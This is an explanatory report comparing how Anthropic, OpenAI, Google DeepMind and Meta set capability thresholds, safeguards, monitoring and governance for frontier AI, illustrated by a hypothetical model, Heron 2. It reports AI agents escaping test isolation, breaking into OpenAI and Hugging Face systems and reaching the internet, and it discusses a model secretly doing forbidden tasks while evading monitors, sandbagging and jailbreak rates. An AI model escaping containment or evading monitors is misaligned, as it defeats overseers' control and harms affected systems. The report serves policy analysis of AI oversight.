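| Biological and chemical weapons | Known weapons: significantly helps people with basic technical training to make and use weapons with serious catastrophic potential. Novel weapons: replaces scarce world-class experts, with possible harm on the scale of COVID-19 or worse | High: meaningfully helps novices create known threats. Critical: enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole production cycle without people | Critical: helps actors with low to medium resources, adding expected harm at severe scale. Tracked: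 the same actors, with a material risk of significant but not severe harm | High: could substantially contribute to the spread of medium-impact weapons among less skilled people, or of high-impact or novel weapons among experts |
| Cyberattack | None | High: automates whole attacks on reasonably hardened targets, or the discovery and use of relevant flaws. Critical: does so for unknown flaws of all severities in many hardened critical systems, or devises and carries out novel attacks from a general goal | Critical: helps enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm at severe scale | High: could substantially contribute to large-scale casualties or significant financial loss through network intrusion, newly found flaws or mass fraud |
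| Automated AI research | Replaces all the company's research staff at up to five times the cost, or progress doubles, plausibly because of automation | High: equals a strong mid-career engineer as assistant to every researcher. Critical: a superhuman research agent, or a new generation of models in a fifth of the 2024 time, for several months | Critical: has substantially accelerated AI progress, or can fully automate any Google team that improves AI, at similar cost | High: could substantially contribute to AI development outrunning the company's ability to evaluate it |
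| Loss of control or misalignment | Staff rely heavily on a system with wide access and some capacity for deception, so that it could plausibly commit sabotage that raises the odds of a later catastrophe | None; under research | Tracked: enough stealth and awareness of its situation that Google cannot rule out its significantly undermining human control | High: could substantially contribute to failure of safety testing before release, or of monitoring in use |

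Meta also has a critical level for each danger. A model reaches it if continued development alone could substantially contribute to a scenario, or if its release could uniquely enable one and Meta cannot reduce that risk.

The levels in OpenAI's column may change. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 18 August that the company considered its framework a poor fit for the systems it was now building. OpenAI was still using these levels on 1 September, when its *Path to Astra* announced the first model to reach Critical for hacking.

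A company may take a danger seriously even if its cell in the table is empty. OpenAI has "research categories" for abilities that it can't yet measure well enough or that don't cause severe harm directly. These include working for long periods without human direction, deliberately doing badly in tests, and undermining safeguards. The lack of a threshold for offensive cyber operations in Anthropic's framework is harder to explain. Anthropic (2026) proposed in June that developers have legal duties covering such operations, so it evidently considers the danger serious enough for a law.

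Developers agree more on the subjects than on the wording. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) found an emerging consensus on much the same three subjects as METR's comparison, except that advanced autonomous behaviour replaced automated AI research. It noted that methods of assessing autonomous behaviour were still developing.

Outside that core, the lists differ. Google DeepMind has a harmful manipulation threshold, which it labels exploratory, for models that can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, resulting in severe harm. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says the company handles persuasion outside the framework, through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. OpenAI requires a Tracked Category to involve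 harm that is immediate or cannot be remedied, and slow manipulation of public opinion would fit that requirement poorly. Google DeepMind also considers manipulation slower than other dangers and easier for society to resist, but it keeps the threshold and gives this as a reason for moderate security.

The companies also treat nuclear and radiological weapons differently. Google DeepMind groups them with biological and chemical weapons. OpenAI is researching the risk they pose, and Meta argues that the main obstacle to building a nuclear weapon is getting the material, which a chatbot cannot supply. Meta is the only one of the four to list mass fraud as a catastrophic outcome, and it is studying AI that controls machines such as swarms of drones.

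Amazon's 2025 framework sets one critical threshold in each of three areas: weapons of mass destruction, offensive cyber operations and automated AI research. Microsoft's framework also covers these weapons and cyber operations, but its third area is advanced autonomy, and it rates models from low to critical in each area. Both companies describe their thresholds in words, whereas SpaceXAI uses benchmark scores. NVIDIA, one of the three companies without capability thresholds in METR's comparison, rates a model's overall risk instead.

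### Google's critical and tracked levels

Until April 2026, Google's framework had only one kind of capability threshold, the Critical Capability Level. Version 3.1 added the Tracked Capability Level, which covers models that could do significant but not severe harm. Google DeepMind handles models at both levels in much the same way, with safeguards and a review of the remaining risk, but it requires a full safety case and sets alert thresholds only for critical levels.

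A lower level makes sense for biological weapons. With a single threshold, a model that could help someone kill a few hundred people might not count as dangerous under Google DeepMind's framework, because the harm would not be "severe". The new level requires some response to such a model without treating it like one that could start a pandemic. But Google DeepMind doesn't define the boundary between significant and severe harm, so reviewers must decide which level a borderline model has reached.

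Rijo (2026), in *Google raises security to level 2+*, counted five critical levels and two tracked ones. The change log mentions tracked "levels" for weapons, but the framework defines only one. Rijo described three of the log's six changes as editorial. The other three added the tracked level for weapons, recommended stronger security for models past the thresholds for weapons, hacking and manipulation, and merged misalignment with automated AI research.

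The merger of misalignment and AI research into one section is the most debatable change. Misalignment had been a separate, exploratory subject. Both critical levels in the section concern research, while the ability to evade oversight has only a tracked level, which Google DeepMind defines as a risk of significant but not severe harm. Yet that level describes a model that might significantly undermine human control, which sounds severe. Google DeepMind reasons that misalignment risk only begins at this level and grows once a model can also speed up AI research. That may be right for a model in a chat window, but it is less convincing for one that helps run security systems, because such a model could do great damage without being good at research.

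The test for the tracked level is cautious because doubt is enough reason to act. A model reaches the level if Google DeepMind "cannot rule out" that the model would significantly undermine control. For weapons, by contrast, the company has to judge that the model does provide help.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, has since applied both kinds of level, assessing critical and tracked levels separately for weapons and for loss of control. On research, Google found that AI was automating some parts of the work, with humans still involved, but found no significant acceleration of AI development as a whole. The manipulation threshold is exploratory, yet the assessment against its critical level runs to about eleven pages, roughly twice as many as the one for weapons.

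### One model under four frameworks

Suppose Heron's developer has trained a successor, Heron 2, and gives the same four test results to reviewers from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. Each reviewer applies only their own company's framework. All the figures are invented.

In the biological trial, science graduates with no laboratory experience try to produce a known pathogen that could kill several hundred people. Their success rate is 10% with textbooks and the internet, 27% with last year's public AI models, and 30% with Heron 2.

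In the hacking tests, Heron 2 solves 90% of the simple puzzles within ten attempts. In two of ten attacks on a realistic copy of a company network with standard defences, it reaches its goal without setting off an alarm. It finds no previously unknown flaws in widely used software.

Heron 2 is as useful to each researcher as a strong mid-career engineer, but it cannot replace a whole team. Over the past year, the company's models improved 1.6 times as fast as they used to, and staff think Heron 2 is the main reason.

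In the last test, experimenters tell Heron 2 to secretly carry out a forbidden task while doing its ordinary job. It completes both, and the monitoring system catches it in four of ten attempts. It has never tried anything like this without instructions. Staff across the company use it to write and check code, with access to sensitive systems.

| Test | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
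| Pathogen | Probably not crossed | High | Tracked level | High or moderate, depending on the baseline |
| Hacking | No threshold | High | Unclear | High |
| AI research | Not crossed | High | Unclear | Probably not crossed |
| Secret task | Crossed | No threshold | Tracked level | Probably not crossed |

The verdicts on the pathogen differ because the frameworks word the size of the harm and the baseline differently. Anthropic requires "serious potential for catastrophic damages", and it uses "catastrophic" for the worst harms, such as the destabilisation of global systems, so several hundred deaths would probably not qualify. OpenAI refers only to "known biological or chemical threats" and sets no minimum death toll, though a dissenting reviewer could cite its general definition of severe harm. Google's reviewer can use the tracked level, which is meant for cases like this.

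OpenAI compares a model with the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind compares it with a world without generative AI. On either basis, Heron 2 triples the success rate, from 10% to 30%. Meta's list of outcomes includes "medium-impact" weapons, so the pathogen qualifies. But Meta defines an uplift study as a comparison with people who already have existing AI models, and on that basis Heron 2 adds only three percentage points. Elsewhere Meta considers what people could do without general-purpose AI. By that comparison the gain would be twenty points, so a reviewer could defend either rating.

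If each new model's success rate is three percentage points higher than the last one's, a company that always compares its model with existing AI may never see a large increase, even as the rate climbs from 10% to 60%. A fixed baseline avoids this problem, but eventually every model will be over the threshold, including many that add nothing to what is freely available.

On hacking, OpenAI's reviewer can decide easily because Heron 2 can automate a whole attack on a reasonably hardened target. It falls short of Critical because it finds no unknown flaws and invents no new methods. Heron 2's success rate of two in ten does not meet Meta's general rule, which requires "reliable and consistent success". But Heron 2 does match Meta's example of that rule, a model that completes at least one realistic network challenge within ten attempts without raising an alarm. Google's reviewer cannot decide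 from the tests alone, because judging "additional expected harm at severe scale" requires an estimate of who would use Heron 2, against whom, and how well the victims would defend themselves.

The companies set different thresholds for how much a model must accelerate research. Anthropic requires a doubling of the pace, so a 1.6-fold acceleration is too small. Google DeepMind requires progress to have accelerated "substantially", which may or may not include a 1.6-fold acceleration. OpenAI's High level depends on how much help each researcher gets, and Heron 2 fits its description almost exactly. Meta compares the model with a senior research engineer, and Heron 2 does not match one. Meta's threshold would also be met if models mastered new benchmarks in several fields within six months of publication, twice in a row within 18 months.

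If the pace of progress had tripled, it would cross Anthropic's threshold and almost certainly Google's, but not OpenAI's late sign of Critical ability, which requires a fivefold speed-up. The same multiple would also mean slightly different things, because OpenAI measures from the pace of 2024, while Anthropic measures from the fastest pace it has seen over at least three generations of models without much help from AI. In July 2026 Anthropic added that constant or slowing progress would not count, even if it were dramatically faster than it would have been without AI tools.

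The secret task shows that the companies measure different things. Anthropic's threshold covers how a company uses a model as well as what the model can do. Heron 2 crosses it because staff rely on it heavily and it has wide access, and it would fall below the threshold if the company withdrew that access. Google's reviewer cannot rule out that Heron 2 would undermine control, which is enough to trigger action. At Meta, Heron 2 passes a first checkpoint and goes on to harder tests, where it would have to evade monitoring with "high consistency" to reach the threshold, and it was caught four times in ten. OpenAI has no threshold for this risk, but its framework suggests a separate report on misalignment safeguards for any model that is High in another area, as Heron 2 is.

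The number of crossings is a misleading measure of how strict a developer is. OpenAI has the most, with three, and Anthropic the fewest, with one, but OpenAI's High level is meant to catch models earlier than Anthropic's research threshold, and Heron 2 does not reach Critical in any area. Strictness depends as much on what a crossing requires of the company as on how easily it happens.

### How far the thresholds can be compared

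Common levels would be useful to the companies themselves, because parts of their frameworks already depend on comparisons with rivals. Google DeepMind's reviewers can count a rival's weaker safeguards in favour of a release, but they first have to place the rival's model on Google's scale, and its developer will have tested it against a different one. Anthropic's competitor condition is similarly hard to apply, because it covers rivals with a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses Anthropic's own threshold for automated research. A rival has no particular reason to publish the figures Anthropic would need to judge that.

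Competition gives companies another reason to want common levels. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (1 December 2026) summarises a post in which OpenAI called for shared thresholds that no laboratory could cross without adequate safeguards. Like Anthropic, OpenAI worries about being the only company to hold back, and it argued that under common rules each company would know what its rivals had to do. It wants the first check to concern how well people can monitor a model, but it has not specified the level at which the check would apply.

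However, the definitions may differ because nobody knows the right ones. Anthropic reworded its threshold for novel weapons in May 2026, between its two revisions of the research threshold. Meta calls its understanding of loss of control "nascent". If developers settled on a common level too early, they might have trouble abandoning it. Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, required stronger protection for models that could copy themselves and survive on their own. A year later, the company decided that the level of ability it had originally considered did not need that protection, and turned the threshold into a checkpoint for further tests. If every developer had adopted the 2023 version, they would all have had to agree before any of them could correct it.

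This reply is convincing for AI research and misalignment, because there is no accepted way to say how much acceleration of AI research is dangerous, or how much deception a model must be capable of before its access becomes a worry. Companies may well learn more by trying different definitions than by sharing one, provided they publish the results.

It is much weaker for biological weapons and hacking. More research won't settle two choices: whether to compare a model with the tools of 2021, with no generative AI, or with last year's models, and how many deaths make a harm severe. The four companies' thresholds for known biological weapons are now similar enough to compare roughly, since all concern help for people without much skill or money. But the pathogen trial shows that a rough comparison is unreliable for models near the threshold, where a decision is most likely to depend on it.

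Companies could fix much of this without agreeing on a single threshold. A developer that runs a trial with novices could include two control groups, one with only textbooks and the internet and another with existing AI models. It could then publish both groups' success rates and the type of pathogen, so that reviewers at other companies could apply their own definitions to the results. The trial would cost more because it would need more participants.

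## The safeguards and monitoring that follow

Once a model crosses a threshold, its developer has to reduce the risk before releasing the model or developing it further, depending on the level. OpenAI will not release a model at its High level until safeguards have reduced the risk enough. At its Critical level, the requirement also covers development, which can delay work. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how, once Astra looked likely to be Critical for hacking, the company kept many of the model's training and testing jobs paused until staff could move them to more secure systems.

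Frameworks mostly specify the result and let the company choose the means. The right means depend on who, or what, might cause the harm.

### Misuse and misalignment

Suppose Heron 2 has crossed thresholds for biology and hacking. A customer might ask it for help with a pathogen. The model might also, during a harmless task, break into a system that nobody told it to access. Companies call the defences against both "mitigations", but a defence against misuse by customers may do nothing to stop the model from acting on its own.

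Developers guard against misuse by customers with refusal training, classifiers and the power to close accounts. They have recently added activation probes, small detectors that read a model's internal activity rather than its words and cost little to run. *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a digest of research papers from January 2026, judged that probes had become a practical part of companies' defences. It also noted that in Google DeepMind's work on hacking, existing jailbreaks still succeeded more than 1% of the time, whichever method the researchers tried.

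If a safeguard fails 1% of the time, someone who makes 100 attempts has about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup>) of getting through at least once. (This assumes that the attempts are independent, which real ones probably aren't.) So a company that blocks single requests also needs to close accounts quickly, before anyone can make 100 attempts.

A developer can also limit who can use the most dangerous abilities. OpenAI reserves some of its strongest hacking and biology abilities for vetted defenders and researchers, through programs called Daybreak and Rosalind. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) also has a section on trusted access, which covers a scheme called Fairwind.

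These safeguards don't help much if the user means no harm. In July 2026, during an internal test of hacking ability, an OpenAI research model got past the controls meant to keep it off the internet. It broke into part of OpenAI's own research infrastructure and into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for others. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot", according to a Japanese news account, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). A filter on users' requests would have found nothing to block, because OpenAI's own staff were running the test as part of their jobs.

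Defences against misalignment therefore have to act on the model itself. The developer can train it to do what people intend, restrict the files, tools and networks it can reach, and monitor what it does. Google's report groups monitoring and prevention under "AI control", the usual name for measures that should keep a system safe even if the model's aims are wrong.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes the company's four layers of defence: alignment, isolation, safeguards that block dangerous requests or actions, and monitoring and response. If one layer fails, another should prevent the harm, limit it, or alert somebody in time. The company relies mainly on isolation and monitoring during training, when it does not yet know how well the model will behave. Alignment and blocking matter more after release, because a public model can't be used in isolation.

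### Security levels for model weights

A thief who copies Heron 2's weights avoids nearly all of these defences. Google DeepMind therefore recommends a level of security for each of its critical thresholds. It numbers the levels using a scale from RAND, an American research institute, that ranks security by the attacker it should stop. Level 1 should stop amateurs, level 3 organised criminals and insiders, and level 5 the most important operations of the most capable states.

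Version 2.0 of Google's framework, from February 2025, recommended security level 2 for models past its weapons and hacking thresholds, level 3 for a model that substantially speeds up AI research, and level 4 for one that can replace a whole research team. The higher levels are meant to protect against attackers such as governments. A plausible reason for reserving them for AI research models is that a government with a serious weapons programme would gain little from a model that helps beginners make biological weapons, but a model that automates AI research could let it catch up with the leading developers.

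In version 3.1 of its framework, Google DeepMind raised its security recommendation for weapons, hacking and manipulation to "Security Level 2+". Rijo reported that the change log ties the new level to protection "against non-state actors and insider threats". The level does not cover foreign governments, so by Google's own description a state might be able to steal a model with advanced hacking capabilities. Anthropic, by contrast, removed sophisticated insiders in 2025 from the threats its own standard had to protect against.

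The controls are fairly ordinary. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* mentions encryption, multi-factor authentication and approval by more than one person, all of which banks also use. The main argument against choosing the highest level for every model is that these controls burden researchers, who need the weights every day.

The July incident also raises a problem that a scale based on human attackers was not designed to cover. An AI agent that writes code inside the company has some of an employee's access, runs all night, and may be very good at finding security flaws. It makes sense to treat such a model as a possible insider threat, which makes protecting the weights partly the same task as protecting against misalignment.

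### Requirements and illustrations

The security levels are recommendations, and much else in the frameworks is also non-binding. An appendix to OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lists possible safeguards, such as monitoring use and limiting access to trusted users, but labels them illustrative. The company could leave out any of them and still comply, as long as it judged that the remaining safeguards reduced the risk enough.

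Some of OpenAI's later statements are firmer. In August 2026 it required monitoring for all reinforcement learning and testing with tools, for models at least as capable as Sol, one of its existing models. Other commitments in the same announcement are worded less firmly. The company "aims" to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying, so it would be hard to show that a later alert broke a rule. For the most serious alerts, staff "are expected to" pause the work if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

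There is a good argument for leaving the list open. If a framework in June 2026 had required an isolated environment for every hacking test, OpenAI could have met that requirement in July and still had the break-in, since the model got past the controls meant to keep it offline. Staff with a fixed list may also be tempted to stop thinking once they reach the end of it. Anthropic moved away from detailed lists of controls partly because it found its early rules too rigid.

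The problem with an open standard is that the company decides how much safeguarding is enough, often with a release date approaching. A framework would probably work better if it specified matters that don't depend much on technique, such as which models the company monitors and how quickly it must be able to stop one, and left the choice of filters and detectors to the engineers.

OpenAI's November account contains several details of that sort, including a time limit for stopping a model. But it describes current practice, which the company could change without amending its framework. Putting a few of these details into the framework would make them harder to remove without anyone noticing.

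### Monitoring during training

The table is based on OpenAI's August and November accounts, which follow a model from training to release.

| | Training and research | Use by staff | Public use |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the company observes | Everything frontier models produce, their use of tools, any contact with the internet | Everything frontier models produce, especially data going where it should not | Signs of hacking, weapons work, illicit copying of the model, or misbehaviour by the model |
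| Who reviews alerts | Automated reviewers, then safety, security and research staff | Automated reviewers, the employee using the model, and other staff | AI agents and human investigators |
| What can stop the work | Automatic pause if a model gets online; a central stop control; the safety review before the next stage | Blocking classifiers, a paused session, the safety review before release | Blocking classifiers and measures against users |

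OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access and inside several barriers. A sandbox limits what each job may do, a virtual machine separates the job from the computer it runs on, and network controls cut the whole cluster off from the internet. OpenAI also uses teams of its strongest models to continually test whether they can break out, so that engineers can find the gaps first.

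These safeguards matter even for a model that no customer can use, because a model in training has not yet had all its safety training, and researchers may run it on a far larger scale than any customer would. OpenAI gives the example of 10,000 agents working together on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and nobody could read everything they do.

Software therefore checks the model's activity before people do. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes five stages: activation probes, a model that reviews what they flag, an AI agent that investigates, a further automated investigation, and finally human review. The probes run on every token, the small piece of text that a model produces at each step. The later stages use more computing power and check the whole sequence of events, including the model's written reasoning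 where available, for problems such as data theft or unauthorised access.

A model is easier to catch cheating if it writes down its intention in its reasoning. OpenAI therefore tests how easy a model is to monitor, both during training and before release. Developers must also avoid rewarding a model during training merely for looking good to the monitor.

On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent in training exploited a configuration error, got online and sent questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*, reported that the agent still ran for two and a half hours before anyone stopped it. OpenAI then paused training and testing of its most capable models until 1 October, its second such pause in two months. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses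 training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, pointed out that the improvements made after July had not been enough.

Most of that time went on deciding what to do and then doing it. In November OpenAI introduced Control Room, which can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to stop. It acts on the machines that run the model, so it works even if a researcher forgot to build a stop function into their own program. If Control Room itself fails, frontier research models stop as well. (The 35 seconds come from the way the system stores permissions to run, and the company is trying to get the delay down to zero.)

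A faster switch does not speed up the decision to use it, though. OpenAI has made the pause automatic in the clearest case, when a model reaches the internet, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). For more ambiguous behaviour, a person still has to decide whether to interrupt a very expensive training run, knowing that most alarms are false.

### What the 20% measures

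Monitoring on this scale uses a lot of computing power. In August, OpenAI estimated the amount at "roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored". Inference is the computing a model does to produce its output, as opposed to training. Monitoring therefore adds about a fifth to the computing used for the work being monitored, not to the company's total computing.

Suppose Heron's developer has 1,000 units of computing power and spends 300 of them on monitored inference. Monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the inference it covers, so it takes about 60 units, or 6% of the company's total. If the company extended the same monitoring to 600 units of inference, monitoring would use about 120 units, or 12%. Monitoring would reach 20% of all other computing only if everything else the company ran were monitored inference.

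Press accounts were less precise, making the extra computing sound like a share of a much larger total. Constantin called it "a fifth of the machine", and eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* described a 20% increase in computing overhead during development. OpenAI also warned that the amount varies substantially between kinds of training and testing. It made its estimate before widening monitoring further, so the average may have changed.

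Even the correct figure doesn't measure how well the monitoring works, because a company that spends 20% could have a worse monitor than one that spends 5%. The figure also excludes the engineers' time and the weeks of paused training, which may well have cost OpenAI more than the computing did.

### Monitoring of staff use

OpenAI's employees use a model for real work before it is released to the public. The model leaves the isolated research environment and can reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and internal systems. OpenAI regards this as a major change in risk, because the model's actions now directly affect the systems the company uses to build and run its products.

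A model must pass tests of its alignment and of how easy it is to monitor before it reaches this stage. Some tests check for particular failures, such as bypassing a security restriction. Others replay records of earlier programming sessions to see how the new model behaves, which is probably more realistic than an artificial puzzle. The company also installs the same classifiers against hacking and biological misuse that it uses for the public.

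Once staff have the model, the monitors look especially for data leaving the company or going to people without permission to see it. Employees who use OpenAI's programming tool Codex also have Auto-Review by default, which flags potentially risky actions and refers them back to the employee. An earlier monitor that OpenAI described in July 2026 worked similarly. It followed a long session as a whole and could pause it. The employee could then let the model continue if the alarm was false.

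Asking the employee first makes sense because they know what the job was and can dismiss an obvious false alarm in seconds. But they also want the job finished, and someone who has already dismissed many false alarms will probably dismiss the next alert too, so serious alerts ought to go to somebody with no stake in the task. OpenAI's August rules do this for the most serious alerts, which go to safety and security staff as well as researchers.

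All this depends on the monitor being switched on. OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on the training runs and internal uses it considered riskiest, and was not monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do. METR, which tested OpenAI's internal monitoring, reported in October 2026 that coverage was incomplete when testing began and that the company later extended it. By November, OpenAI was monitoring every internal use that involved tools.

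Any company can easily underestimate how dangerous a model is, because it has to estimate the danger before it has seen the model do much. If the estimate is low, nobody monitors the model. Monitoring every model above a fixed level of general ability removes the need for this estimate, but it means monitoring many models that turn out to be harmless.

### Monitoring after release

Public release exposes the model to many more users who are trying to make it do harm. Before release, OpenAI runs more safety tests, attacks the model with automated tools, and reviews the alerts from internal use to see whether the model's behaviour has changed. Outside testers also examine its most capable models. OpenAI has delayed some releases, GPT-6.1 Astra among them, because the models did not yet meet its standards.

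After release, classifiers block some requests immediately, and investigators later look for misuse the classifiers missed. The investigators, both AI agents and people, can compare several accounts and may notice a pattern that no single conversation would reveal. The delay matters more for some harms than for others. Closing an account a week later is a reasonable response to someone slowly copying a model through its answers, but it is too late if the user has already obtained the one missing step in making a weapon.

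Google's Gemini 4 Argon report follows a similar order. Its chapter on safeguards covers training, then measures that act while the model is answering, then monitoring after launch and action against accounts. The chapter is only about five pages long, with roughly a page on AI control. Google separately reports, over about eight pages, how well its safeguards against misuse did in tests, and it gives far more space to whether the model is dangerous in the first place.

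Companies have an understandable reason not to describe their monitoring in full, because the details would help the people they want to catch. But the public then has to take much of the monitoring on trust.

### What would show that a safeguard is enough

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026 while the company's training was still paused, proposes requiring structured safety documents, ideally safety cases, before a developer continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. Its guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating practices, and investigations of misalignment incidents. Including incidents is a good idea because a company then has to address its own failures when it argues for the next run.

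Safety cases come from other dangerous industries, and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes them as arguments about deployment. OpenAI would apply them earlier, to training. It calls safety cases "an aspirational north star" and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of ability brings unpredicted behaviour. The guidelines are an aim for now, though the company says it is working on a framework to formalise the practices.

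For misuse, Google's report separates coverage tests, which check whether the safeguards respond to the range of dangerous requests they are meant for, from robustness tests, which check whether they hold up against people who try to break them. Both are necessary because a filter that catches every plainly worded question about pathogens might still fail against a competent jailbreak.

The number of tests matters too. In the earlier example, Heron's filters stopped 99 attempts in 100 and the risk was still ten times the limit, so the developer would need filters that stop 999 in 1,000. If testers make 100 attempts and all of them fail, that is weak evidence that the filters are this good, because a filter that lets through 3% of attempts would produce the same result about one time in twenty (0.97<sup>100</sup> is roughly 0.05). To be equally confident that the true rate is below one in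 1,000, the developer needs about 3,000 attempts without a success, and even then only if the testers are as skilled and persistent as real attackers.

Evidence about monitors has a similar weakness. OpenAI tested its July monitor by replaying a small set of cases in which the model had misbehaved, and the new safeguards caught considerably more of them. This is a sensible first check, but the engineers already knew what those cases looked like. The company has since added simulated attacks, attempts by testers to defeat the system, and audits of current internal traffic. The audits may be the most valuable because they can reveal behaviour that nobody thought to simulate.

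Several layers can be much safer than one, but only if they fail for different reasons. If isolation fails one time in 100 and monitoring misses one breach in 100, both fail together one time in 10,000, provided the failures are independent. The July failures were not independent. The isolation failed while the monitoring was off, and underestimating the model may well have contributed to both. In September the isolation failed again, but the monitoring caught it. Two incidents are too few to establish a rate, and there may be many more, since California sued OpenAI in November over at least 80 alleged escapes from test environments. A safety case that multiplies small probabilities should explain why one mistake could not defeat both layers.

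Outsiders will have trouble checking any of this from the public version of a model. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the AI policy research centre GovAI, recommends giving independent assessors access like an employee's so that they can examine monitoring, security controls and alignment. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, reports that risks now appear during development itself. That is a reason to start assessments early, since the most dangerous period may be over before an outside tester receives the finished model.

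For Heron 2, a convincing case would state the failure rate the developer can tolerate, include enough realistic tests to support it, and list the uses that nobody monitors. It would also include a drill in which staff receive a genuine-looking alert without warning and the assessors time how long the model keeps running. Because almost any result can look good enough after a year's work on a model, the case should state in advance which result would make the developer stop.

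## Who decides, and who can change the rules

A safety case can state in advance which result should stop the work, but someone in the company still has to read the result and order the stop. That decision can be affected by whoever assesses how dangerous a model is, approves it for further training or release, grants exceptions, or amends the framework.

Suppose Heron 2 has crossed a threshold and its safeguards aren't ready, but the chief executive wants to release it. The chief executive could ask the assessors to reconsider whether it crossed the threshold. If they uphold their finding, the chief executive could approve the release anyway, on the ground that the remaining risk is acceptable. If the framework forbids that, an exception may apply. If none does, the company could change the rule. A strict approval rule therefore does little if the same person also controls the exceptions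 and amendments.

### Who holds each power

| Power | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assess | Internal experts draft; the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer judge the result | Safety Advisory Group, which advises | Framework names no team | Chief AI Officer and Director of Alignment and Risk |
| Approve | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Chief executive or a delegate; the board can reverse the decision | Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum | Depends on the risk level that the same two officials assign |
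| Grant an exception | Board and Long-Term Benefit Trust, if the case rests largely on rivals' risks | Chief executive or a delegate, on four conditions, if a rival is less careful | Unnamed "governance function" | Built into the text: some security duties apply only where "commercially practicable" |
| Amend | Chief executive and officer propose, board approves, Trust advises | Safety Advisory Group recommends, chief executive or a delegate decides | Framework names nobody | Company publishes a change log |

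It is more useful to know whether a framework gives the board, or anyone else, a say before a release than whether the board can dismiss a chief executive who ignores it, because any board can do that.

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer usually make decisions under the company's safety policy, and only then send them to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees that elects a majority of the board. They also propose changes to the policy. The main check on their power is that other people see the evidence. At least 200 employees receive the complete Risk Report, and the board receives both the report and the internal criticism of it.

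OpenAI separates advice from decision more clearly. Its Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff from across the company, reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive picks, decides and doesn't have to follow the recommendation. A board committee oversees the process, and the board can reverse the decision. On paper, this is a broader veto than Anthropic's board has over an ordinary release. But the board has to learn of a problem in time, and withdrawing a model after a month can't undo what people have already done with it.

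The advisers also depend on the staff who run the assessments. The *Financial Times* reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. Outsiders have little evidence to judge by, because a team can lose most of its staff without changing its name, and the same people can continue the work elsewhere if the name is dropped.

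At Google, the Launch Review forum approves releases of models, and other reviews cover the applications built on them. Google also has an AGI Futures Council, which advises on long-term risks and whose members come from Google's senior management and the board of its parent company, Alphabet. Google describes these bodies in its annual responsibility report, which it can rewrite without amending the framework.

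Outside reviewers can influence an assessment without controlling it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold for automated research. METR had seen a private version of the report and much other unpublished data. Anthropic could redact non-public information from the review, though METR could disclose that there were redactions. METR could therefore disagree in public, but only Anthropic could change its finding.

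Five days later Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes the filing, which bases the finding on "what we expect from future models" and on the overall rate of progress. A day before the filing, Anthropic had concluded in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, with some uncertainty, that this model did not meet it. As Zinner points out, both statements can be true. Because expected progress counts toward the threshold, the people who make the forecast have a lot of say over when the stricter rules start.

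### The exception for other companies' risks

Under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the officer can't decide alone in one situation. They may want to go ahead partly because other developers' models are dangerous anyway, so Anthropic's own model adds little risk. The policy calls this a marginal risk analysis. If it plays "a major role" in the decision, the board and the Trust must both approve the Risk Report.

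Anthropic must also publish more if it finds that the industry as a whole is imposing a high level of risk and it relies partly on a marginal argument to continue. Its report must then cover how its models and safeguards compare with competitors', how much that comparison mattered, the benefits of continuing, and what the company has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

A veto is sensible here because, when a release is worth a lot of money, it is easy to believe the argument that someone else would do it anyway. But the policy doesn't specify who judges whether this argument plays "a major role", and the people who write the justification can make its role look minor. Anthropic's rule for a similar judgement would work better here. A Risk Report counts as significantly redacted if any one of the officer, the chief executive, the board or the Trust thinks it is.

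### What Anthropic's policy used to promise

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, from May 2025, committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risks "below acceptable levels". This commitment did not depend on what other developers did, so if Heron 2 had been an Anthropic model with unfinished safeguards, the company would have had to hold it back even if no rival did the same.

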